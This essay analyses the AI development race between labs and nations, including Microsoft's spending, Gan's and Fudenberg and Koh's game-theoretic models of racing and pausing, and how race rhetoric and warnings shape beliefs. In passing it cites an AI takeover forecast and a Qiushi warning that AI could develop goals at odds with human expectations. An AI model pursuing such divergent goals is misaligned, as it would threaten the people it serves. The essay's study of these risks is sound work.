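Microsoft planned to spend somewhat less than Google, where Demis Hassabis expected human-level AI within a few years. But Microsoft's plans seem to have grown more during the year than Google's, and it attributed the small cut in October to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Morgan Stanley's *Microsoft’s Nadella* reports that in March 2026 Nadella defended the spending by comparing it with Microsoft's investment in its cloud when he took over in 2014. People had told him then that it was too late, but Microsoft built anyway, and the cloud became one of its main sources of growth. A firm that reasons this way can hurry to catch up in a market where it expects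 several winners.

So the head of a company can commit more than $100 billion a year to AI without expecting AGI soon. But this does not show that the spending would continue if everybody stopped expecting it. Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon rents it to Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Microsoft had nearly $627 billion of contracted sales still to deliver in the summer of 2026. Some of the buyers expect AGI soon, although Nadella doubted it, and if they stopped expecting it, some of the orders would disappear.

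It is also hard to know what a company's leaders believe. Google's executives did not mention superintelligence on their October earnings call either, despite Hassabis's forecast, so the silence of Amazon's executives is poor evidence that they have doubts. Nadella doubted only some of the beliefs said to drive the race. He seems to have expected the owner of the platform to do very well, which is also a belief about who will gain the most.

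Capital spending also isn't a risky choice in itself, since a new data centre can serve customers or run safety tests. Spending plans therefore can't show whether doubters also cut corners. To find that out, we would need to compare how long doubters and believers test models of similar capability when their rivals are equally close.

Nadella's views have since changed, which might seem to allow a comparison of Microsoft before and after the change. In September 2026 he said that superintelligence must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). By November he was calling himself "AGI-pilled", at least about AI's possible effects on the economy and politics (Slashdot, 2026, *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now*). In December he argued that AI was already capable enough for much office work and that firms should ask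 "how much intelligence the task is worth" before picking a model (Constantin, 2026, *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*).

But the October spending plans came before he called himself AGI-pilled. If Microsoft spends more in 2027, that would be weak evidence that his change of mind caused the increase, because firms whose leaders did not change their minds also plan to spend more. Someone can also expect AI to transform the economy without expecting the first developer to gain a decisive advantage.

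### Gan's three motives

A model lets us remove one motive while leaving the others unchanged, which the comparison of firms does not. Gan divides a lab's motives for speed into discounting, the hazard externality and the contest for the prize. The three labs in his model always put 5% of their compute into safety research, and each divides the rest between capability research and serving customers.

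Slowing down gives safety research more time before AI reaches each level of capability. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds. Delay also means spending longer with systems that are already dangerous, but over most of the range he considers, the extra research removes more danger than the longer exposure adds. He calls the net reduction in danger from one more month the *value of a month*. When labs race at full speed, it is 8.3%, meaning that the total hazard would fall by 0.083 if all three labs took a month longer. The total hazard at full speed is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month falls as the labs slow down, so they keep slowing until it no longer outweighs the disadvantages of waiting, which depend on the three motives.

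A month's delay postpones the reward, which lowers its present value by 0.25% at an interest rate of 3% a year. If a common rule delays every lab, none falls behind, so discounting is the only loss. The labs would then accept another month of delay as long as it removed at least 0.25% of hazard.

Each lab now decides for itself. A lab that delays alone reduces the total hazard by only a third as much as if all three delayed, since the other two carry on as before. It still bears the full loss from its own delay, so it will wait only if the value of a month is at least three times 0.25%, or 0.75%. The difference is the hazard externality, because the lab's delay also protects its rivals and the lab gains nothing from doing so.

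Finally, a lab that delays alone may lose the prize. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of everything at stake, and that the labs keep the other half whoever wins. Each month of lead raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%. Falling a month behind therefore reduces what a lab expects to get by 2.5%, in addition to the 0.25% from discounting. The lab still gets only a third of the safety benefit, so it will wait only if the value of a month is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

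In general, the value of a month must be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of the last two motives.

| | Value of a month needed for delay | Compute for research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
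|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three motives** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| **No hazard externality** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(Gan does not report the 37 months, but they follow from his formula. The 6% assumes that safety research stays at 5% of compute. If the rule also raised it to 25%, the chance would be about 4%.)

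### Why the causes have no fixed shares

Removing the contest first achieves 91% of the common rule's reduction in the chance of catastrophe. If the labs first had to count all of the hazard they create, perhaps because a law made them liable to one another, removing the contest afterward would account for only 39% of the reduction. The average over the two orders is 65%.

In the milder scenario, where full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is done before removing the hazard externality and 20% if it is done after. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality accounts for more of this gap than the contest does.

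The order in which the two causes are added matters because their effects multiply. In the high-risk scenario, the externality alone triples the value that a month must have before a lab will wait, from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest alone makes it 11 times as high, or 2.75%, and the two together make it 33 times as high. Averaging the results from the two orders is a convention. It seems fair because it treats both orders equally, but there is no single correct way to divide a multiplied effect between its causes.

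By the same arithmetic, the contest matters less in the milder scenario. It only has to multiply the required value by about 2.3 to produce the same racing speed, while the externality still triples that value.

These figures come from two illustrative scenarios and don't estimate what real labs do. Gan bases the milder scenario on one group's forecast of an AI takeover by 2100. Because he fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed, the contest's share is whatever discounting and the externality leave unexplained, which is all but 0.75 of the 8.3 points.

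But the labs might be going that fast because they think AI is much less dangerous than the scenario assumes. If racing at full speed carried less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, Gan's labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates between 5% and 10%, though not for a race at full speed, for which Gan thinks the figure should be higher. Still, three labs that shared the researchers' view might go at the assumed speed even if they didn't care who came first. A common rule would slow them down even then, because each would still be ignoring the danger to the other two.

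### Who can claim the result

The contest term measures how much arriving early helps a lab win the prize. Someone who holds the belief-first view can say that this term is the belief in first-mover advantage, and that removing it accounts for most of the change in the high-risk scenario. The race is sensitive to this term. If a month's lead were worth half as much, the labs would put 8% of their compute into research and arrive in 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. If it were worth twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows.

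A defender of the competition-first view can reply that the contest is mild. A lab a full year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all are level. That is far from a decisive strategic advantage, or even a winner-take-all market. Customers' reluctance to change suppliers might make a year's lead worth that much. If so, the labs may be responding to an advantage they can see in their sales figures, which no argument about superintelligence would change.

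The number of rivals also affects the risk when the value of a lead stays the same. With two labs instead of three, each puts 11% of its compute into research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, each puts in 95% and the chance is 81%. This separate effect of competition is hard to observe in real companies, and Gan's result depends partly on how he counts danger. He assumes that an extra lab does not by itself add to the industry's total hazard. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, research need not keep rising as labs join, though the overall danger still increased in the cases he calculated.

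Without the contest, the labs still finish 14 months sooner than under the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percentage points higher. This added risk does not depend on a belief that being first brings an advantage. In the milder scenario it is similar, at 6 to 7 points, but makes up a much larger share of the total. So if Gan's assumptions are roughly right, the risk that racing would still add if no lab believed in a first-mover advantage is small compared with a 75% chance of disaster, but not small in itself.

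Gan's model is a poor test of the competition-first view as a whole, for two reasons. First, its labs are rewarded only at the end. They give up compute that could serve customers, but their calculations leave out the revenue from those customers, whereas the RAND report includes interim returns. The model therefore cannot be used to measure the strength of competition for present customers, which is the main motive on the competition-first view. Second, the model begins when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering. Everyone in it knows that much more powerful AI is coming soon, so it cannot show how hard the labs would race if AGI were forty years away.

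It does show that one lab can achieve little by changing its mind. If one of the three cut its research to the level of the common rule, perhaps because its leaders no longer cared about the prize, the other two would slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule achieves when it binds all three. A pledge that sets no limit on speed, like the White House Accord of September 2026, would not change the labs' motives for racing.

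A change in the industry's structure, by contrast, could slow the labs without changing any belief about AGI. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added for itself and the others, in proportion to what it gained. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. He acknowledges that real labs publish late, keep some research private and cannot stop foreign rivals from using what they release.

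### When competition makes firms wait

Competition always makes labs go faster in Gan's model, but in Choi and colleagues' model it can also make companies go slower. Their model has two companies with similar products that may turn out to be unsafe. Each can release its product at once, or test it first and release it in the next period if the test finds nothing wrong. A company whose product causes harm pays damages and withdraws it. If only one company releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

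This example uses their formulas. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 33% chance that both are safe. Testing always finds the problem. A safe product with the market to itself earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in damages. If both companies release at once, they share the market and the damages, and each can expect to earn 0.24. If both wait, each can expect to earn 0.29. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market a company keeps by releasing early.

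| Share kept by the first to release | Releases while rival waits | Waits while rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 0.32 | 0.16 | Both release at once |
| **70%** | 0.25 | 0.22 | Both release at once, or both wait |
| **60%** | 0.22 | 0.25 | Both wait |

When the first company keeps 90%, both companies release untested products even though both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The race involves a product that is hard to dislodge, but no AGI and no permanent winner. When the first company keeps 70%, the game is a trust dilemma, and Choi and colleagues attribute the hurried outcome to the fear of missing out.

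A race to the bottom is more likely when competing companies' products are similar. If one product is safe, the other probably is too, so each company expects to face a competitor later and has more to gain from entering the market first. This is a concern in AI because developers build their systems in much the same way.

However, similarity can also make companies wait. Suppose that the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and that testing catches only three quarters of unsafe products. The first company to release would keep 60% of the market. If both release at once, each can expect to earn 0.10, and if both wait, each can expect 0.07. If only one releases, it can expect 0.04, while the other can expect 0.16 because it learns from its rival's experience whether its own product is safe. Each company therefore prefers to let the other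 go first, and neither releases anything, although both would earn more if they released together.

Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the companies' point of view. If an unsafe product does far more harm to the public than its maker pays for, and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off when both companies wait, so competition would unintentionally protect the public.

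If the first-mover advantage stays the same while the chance of an unsafe product rises, the model's outcome shifts from a race to the bottom, to insufficient entry, and then to no company releasing early, with or without a competitor. Companies hold back because they pay for some of the harm and can learn from a rival's accident. Neither would help much if the first accident were an irreversible catastrophe. The model therefore fits ordinary AI products better than the systems that worry people most, but ordinary products are also where the competition-first view is most plausible.

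Even there, competition alone does not make companies hurry. In the first example, if an early company kept only half the market once its rival arrived, it would have no reason to release an untested product, whatever it expected the rival to do. The competition-first view still depends on some reward for being early, though an ordinary advantage, such as customers' reluctance to switch, could be enough.

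## The view that the race also produces the beliefs

On the *feedback view*, racing creates and strengthens the beliefs that justify it. A company in a race has reason to tell governments and investors that AGI is close and that a rival may get it first. The money it raises this way may bring AGI closer. Its competitors also have reason to distrust what it reports about the dangers. If so, these beliefs are both a cause and an effect of the race.

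### Who gains from talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim traced how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and Liu drew on this research for an article in Transformer. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI argued for more military spending on AI to counter China, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

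This shows who gained from the story, but not that it changed anyone's mind. It seems to have failed to persuade at least once. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to seek billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, partly out of concern that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. After ChatGPT appeared that November, it became a popular view in Washington that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give its owner lasting dominance. According to Transformer, those who seem to have shaped the administration's thinking include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and RAND. They may have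 persuaded officials because they had good arguments.

The Trump administration's position is harder to reconcile with the belief-first view. Several of Trump's officials and advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration still talked about a race but changed its definition of winning, which now meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", in the words of Trump's adviser David Sacks. Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America would win by selling them abroad, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls.

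So these officials, at least, kept talking about a race after they gave up a belief that was supposed to produce such talk. But policy did change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the decision to allow Nvidia's H200 chips into China, under certain conditions, as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were racing. Beliefs about AGI may have affected policy more than rhetoric, although Nvidia's lobbying could also explain the decision.

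In November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already worried that talk of an AI race could cause harm, including a greater risk of conflict. They looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead, which assumes that descriptions affect behaviour. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", and Liu adds that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, contains a similar warning.

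The trust dilemma shows how the prophecy could fulfil itself. With the payoffs used earlier, each side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Suppose both would hold back, but American officials become convinced that China is almost certain to race. The United States then races, and China sees this and has good reason to race too. The officials' belief was wrong when they formed it, but what they observe afterwards will support it. When a moderator on the podcast Sinica asked whether "rivalry" was the right word for relations between the two countries in technology, one answer was "yes, because both sides believe it is". Such a belief can make the two countries rivals by giving each a reason to compete.

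A few signs point to such a process. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. That is only one person's remark. Actions can have the same effect as words. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls on technology push China to look for leverage over the United States, possibly including over Taiwan. Americans who already thought China was racing would probably take China's response as confirmation.

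### Forecasts that racing makes true

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends partly on how much people will spend on building it. Aschenbrenner, who thought AGI could arrive by 2027, also called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. His fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. If more people act on his advice, AGI is likely to come sooner, which would make his forecast look better.

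*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor who believed in this first-mover advantage had to invest soon, and the investment would help Anthropic become one of those companies.

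In Gan's model, labs finish in 18 months if they race and 69 under a common rule, which gives some idea of how much racing can affect a timeline. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree by more than four years, because one expects a race and the other expects the rule. But the effect is limited, since labs that raise the share of compute they use for research from 8% to 50% finish only 11 months sooner. The model also starts when AI is already very capable, so it is little help in judging whether enthusiasm in 2024 could turn a forty-year timeline into a three-year one.

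Feedback between beliefs and spending can amplify a change in expected timelines. Suppose a technical breakthrough makes everyone expect AGI 12 months sooner. Developers respond by spending more, which brings AGI another six months closer. Forecasters notice, developers spend more again, and AGI comes another three months closer. If each round has half the effect of the one before, the total is 24 months, twice the effect of the breakthrough alone. If each round had a larger effect than the one before, timelines would keep shrinking until money, chips or electricity ran out. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to the truth.

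Racing may also shorten timelines, as the racers expected, while undermining their belief that the winner will gain a large advantage. If investors fund several labs because they think the winner will take everything, those labs may reach AGI at about the same time, with none far ahead. Amadori and colleagues report a marked increase in the number of projects explicitly aiming for superintelligence, including at Meta and Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues found rapid turnover among the leading models by share of sales, which is some evidence that competitors can catch up, although share of sales is an imperfect measure of a technical lead. People who notice this may have less reason to race, so the feedback can sometimes weaken itself.

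### Why labs discount a rival's warnings

Rivalry can also distort the evidence about danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting risks. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

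An example with invented numbers shows how much this suspicion matters. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of system is dangerous, and knows that its rival would certainly warn it if so. If the rival would raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there was no danger, a warning should raise the lab's estimate to 83%. If the rival would raise a false alarm half the time, the same warning should raise it to only 33%, even if the evidence behind the warning is equally good. The more a rival gains by slowing others down, the less weight a lab should give its warnings.

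In the model, a lab can make this worse by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning seem more severe, which can undermine trust in shared evidence. A warning is most credible when the lab receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

The other main result is that labs set too high a threshold for acting on risk because they fear losing their position. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the term for systems that stay in a state once its original cause has gone. Suppose one lab stops for a safety project whenever it puts the risk above 30%, while its rival waits for 90%. The first lab keeps stopping alone and falling behind, so it raises its threshold to 90% too. Both labs might now prefer 30%, but neither wants to go back alone, so a lab may do nothing even when it fully believes a warning.

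In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), a lab can prove to its rival that a danger is real. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced labs, so the warning also suggests that the lab that issued it is ahead.

In Ding's numerical example, a rival gains 10 by speeding up if the lab that issued the warning is advanced, and nothing if it is not. Either way, the rival loses 6 by speeding up, half of it from the danger that the warning confirmed. It will therefore speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the other lab is advanced. Of all the labs that find such a danger, 70% are advanced. But advanced labs lose the most when a rival chases them, so they are more likely to stay silent. Only 18% of them publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, which lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced labs to exactly 60%.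 The rival is then indifferent, and speeds up after about 61% of warnings. If it sped up after every warning, more advanced labs would stay silent, and too few warnings would come from advanced labs for chasing to be worthwhile.

Competition distorts beliefs in two ways in this example. The public hears least from the labs that are furthest ahead, and a warning about danger makes a rival think AI is advancing faster. Warnings still do more good than harm if a lab's only reason to publish them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. But if governments or the public reward labs enough for publishing warnings, the harm from the additional racing those warnings cause can outweigh the protection they provide.

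A lab can doubt that a rival's model is dangerous and still take the technical advance seriously. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools, though the programme had started in February. Ding acknowledges that public records can't establish whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is clearer evidence that labs respond to news of progress in OpenAI's report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

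### Whether China is racing to AGI

The feedback view would be especially important if Americans were racing against an opponent that had not entered the race. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing the argument that America must slow down to keep control of AI, but that it can't unless China does too, and China won't. People who make this argument often begin by telling him that they are not experts on China.

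The Chinese government's plans give little evidence that it is racing. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on getting AI into other industries. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit it to any particular approach. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials who want AI widely used at home and under state control.

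Chinese firms fit this picture less well. Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build it. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, June 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap in AI that can improve itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may want to build AGI without expecting it to let anyone dominate the world.

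Funding is a poor guide to what these firms believe. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes their focus on other kinds of progress to constraints on the industry and to government policy. A firm short of chips would work on efficiency even if it were certain that AGI would decide everything.

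The government may also be changing its mind. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. It shows that influential people in China are thinking about an intelligence explosion, but not that they want to win one.

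Some Chinese firms were probably pursuing AGI by late 2026, but there was little public sign that the state was racing for decisive advantage. This fits the feedback view, since American talk and export controls may have pushed the firms toward AGI. It fits the belief-first view equally well, because the firms could also see what the new models could do, and Aschenbrenner expected that to bring China into the race. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether Chinese decisions followed American policies and speeches or the release of better models.

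### Real rivalry and self-serving beliefs

Critics of the feedback view can point out that the competition is real. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted in 2017 that talk of a race partly reflected actual changes, such as research groups competing for a small pool of talent. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the collection of essays, thinks competition between nations over AI is inevitable and objects only to treating it as an arms race. On this account, talk can intensify the race, but some competition would exist without it.

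Talk of a race may also matter less than its critics fear. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, one speaker describes the race as a rationalisation that Americans add to policies after the fact, and doubts that it motivates most of those policies. If politicians would have built the data centres and bought the weapons anyway, dropping the talk of a race would change little. But the speaker accepts that some people on both sides do believe they are in a race and act on that belief.

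Another reply is that AI progress is observable. METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete on their own was doubling about every seven months, and lobbying cannot change what a model is able to complete. This reply is strong for the belief that AI is improving quickly, even though racing paid for some of the improvement. It is weaker for the belief that the first to build AGI will dominate everyone else, because nobody has observed this. Claims about a foreign government's intentions are also hard to check. So we should expect self-interest and suspicion to distort beliefs about decisive advantage and rivals more than beliefs about present capabilities.

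Finally, a belief can be useful to the people who spread it and still be true. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote on this point, thinks it plausible that AI will eventually allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. Technology companies' interests are a reason to give their claims less weight, but not to believe the opposite. The companies' critics have connections too. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and has close links with Anthropic, which Liu's article discloses.

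### Where the loop can be broken

If race and beliefs cause each other, which came first matters less for policy than how strongly each step leads to the next. In the earlier calculation, a breakthrough started the process, but a burst of spending could have started it just as well, and each round would still have had half the effect of the one before. The breakthrough's total effect would fall from 24 months to 16 if developers responded half as much to a change in forecasts, if extra spending sped up progress half as much, or if forecasters reacted half as strongly to the spending. A government could therefore choose whichever step was easiest to weaken. The original 12 months would remain, just as ordinary competition would remain if nobody exaggerated the race.

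A common rule like Gan's changes how beliefs affect speed, and it would work even if everyone still believed in the prize. The effect of correcting beliefs about rivals is less predictable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk. A state that learns it is far ahead may feel able to take more care, but one that learns it is level with its rival may take less. Mistaken beliefs about a rival's weapons helped drive races in the 1940s and 1950s, but accurate beliefs would not always have calmed those races.

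Ding suggests sending warnings through a confidential channel to people who can fix the problem, without informing the rival. When labs in the numerical example can use this channel alongside public warnings, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much. But evidence the rival never sees can't persuade it to slow down. In the early-warning model, joint action depends on rivals being nearly able to check the evidence themselves, and giving them that ability may also show them how far ahead the other lab is. A confidential channel is therefore most useful when outsiders can fix the danger, as with a software flaw, and least useful when the only remedy is for both labs to stop.

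## Whether the same beliefs can lead to both racing and restraint

If a danger can be averted only if every lab stops, what one lab should do depends on what it expects the others to do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer this as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what it would take to coordinate a pause.

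Both men expected very powerful AI within a few years. If Hassabis meant what he said, he could race or stop while holding that belief, depending on what his rivals did, so the race would be partly independent of the belief.

Hassabis's answer is better evidence of a trust dilemma than Amodei's. Hassabis said what he would do if the others stopped, whereas Amodei said only which outcome he would prefer. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but they still race. Neither man was likely to have to act on his answer, because nobody expected every competitor to pause.

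### How much danger it takes

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, models the problem with two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction of the firms' full speed. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once the more advanced firm passes that limit, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capabilities and fall as its rival's improve. A firm that races always goes at full speed, and a firm that paces stays level with safety research.

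Both firms know all of this, so they agree about the technology and the rewards. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At levels of danger in between, both racing and pacing are stable.

The simplest version of the model shows why. It assumes that the risk is the same however far a firm goes beyond the limit. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival at full speed lowers them by 10% a year, and that safety research moves at half of full speed. A firm that slows to that pace gives up 10 percentage points of growth a year if it slows down alone, but only 5 if its rival does the same. Slowing down together is worthwhile if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year, while slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, racing and slowing down together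 are both stable outcomes.

With a risk of 8% a year and a discount rate of 15%, pacing together is worth 10 times a year's current profit to each firm and racing is worth 7.7 times, so both firms would rather pace. But a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will go beyond the limit anyway. A firm that is slightly ahead can reduce it, but only until the rival catches up, and in the meantime it gives up 10 percentage points of growth to avoid 8 percentage points of risk.

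Such a firm doesn't need to be certain of its rival, however. Suppose the leader is half a year's work ahead and slows down for the year that its rival needs to catch up. If the rival then races on, the leader has lost about 2% of what racing would have been worth. If the rival joins the slowdown, the leader gains 24%. So it should slow down if it sees at least a 7% chance that the rival will join. At a risk of 6% a year, it would need to see a 43% chance. (These figures follow from the paper's formulas, but the numbers put into them are invented.)

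The leader may find it hard to judge how likely a rival is to slow down after catching up. In both of the model's stable outcomes, a firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it catches up, so the leader can infer little from that speed about what the firm will do afterwards. If real labs behave similarly, Chinese developers' efforts to close the gap with American ones are poor evidence about whether they would join a slowdown once they caught up.

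Beliefs about the technology still strongly affect the outcome in this model. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed instead of half, both boundaries would fall by half, to 2.5% and 5%. At a risk of 8%, only pacing would then be stable, so the firms would stop racing without learning anything new about each other. Their expectations about each other determine the outcome only when the risk is between the boundaries.

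Whether firms with the same beliefs race or hold back can also depend on how long they have already been racing when they consider slowing down. With the same numbers and a risk of 8%, suppose that two evenly matched firms have raced beyond the limit for some time and then consider waiting for safety research to catch up. If they have raced for less than about 2.3 years, waiting is better for both. If they have raced for longer, they would lose too much growth by waiting and be exposed to the danger for too long, so both would keep racing forever even if each fully trusted the other.

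The firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they also counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, pacing would be stable at lower levels of danger.

### When progress is hidden

In the version of the model discussed so far, each firm sees exactly how advanced its rival is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a version in which rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a fixed delay, so the firm can build up a lead in secret.

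Firms can then sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once it finds that the other has sped up. In the example, this threat is enough if firms detect a speed-up within about 2.1 years when the risk is 6% a year, or within 8.2 years when it is 8%. The example moves slowly by the standards of AI. If profits, danger and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be about 11 weeks and 10 months. The paper suggests that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the labs and report on internal progress, which would help firms detect a speed-up sooner.

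With any such delay, mutual racing is also stable at every level of danger, but only in the weak sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan while the other's plan stays fixed. A plan can meet this standard even if the firm would regret it after seeing what its rival had done. So the result gives more reason to worry that firms could get stuck in a race than to predict that they would.

### Why faster detection can hurt

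In the model that Fudenberg and Koh published two months earlier, a firm that stops cannot start again. The danger comes only from advancing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and knows that the other is rational, neither goes past a certain point in any equilibrium. At that point, going further would add more risk than profit even if the rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue alone.

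Shared beliefs therefore rule out an endless race in this case, which favours the belief-first view. But the result depends on firms being unable to restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could restart, the threat of doing so could sustain a race beyond this point. The same threat could also support stopping earlier. Real labs can restart whenever they like, so a public promise to stop would have less effect than a stop does in the model.

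Fudenberg and Koh then add two complications. A firm notices its rival's stop only after a delay, and it suspects that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In their charts, racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Stopping together is then worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74. Compared with racing forever, a firm that stops alone loses only 0.44, while two firms that stop together each gain almost 9. Even a firm that thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational therefore has a reason to consider stopping.

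The table shows what three plans are worth at that level of trust. The first two assume that a rational rival stops at the same moment, but in the second the firm itself keeps going until it sees proof. The third assumes that a rational rival keeps going until it sees that the firm has stopped.

| Average delay before a stop is noticed | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
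| **4 years** | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | Stopping together and racing are both stable |
| **1 year** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | Only racing is stable |
| **3 months** | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | Certain racing is no longer stable |

With a delay of four years, waiting for proof that a rival has stopped means years of extra danger, so a firm that expects a rational rival to stop now should stop too. With a delay of one year, the proof comes soon enough to be worth waiting for, but if both firms wait, neither stops. With a delay of three months, stopping first is worth more than the 1.18 from racing forever, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. Even then, Fudenberg and Koh's formula guarantees only that the chance of two rational firms racing forever is at most 56%.

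If detection improves gradually, the firms lose the chance to stop together when the delay falls below about 2.3 years, and restraint becomes possible again only when it falls below about seven months. A government that introduced slow inspections could therefore make things worse for a while if the firms had little trust in each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a shorter delay always makes pacing easier to sustain, because each firm knows the other is rational and fears only that it will secretly speed up.

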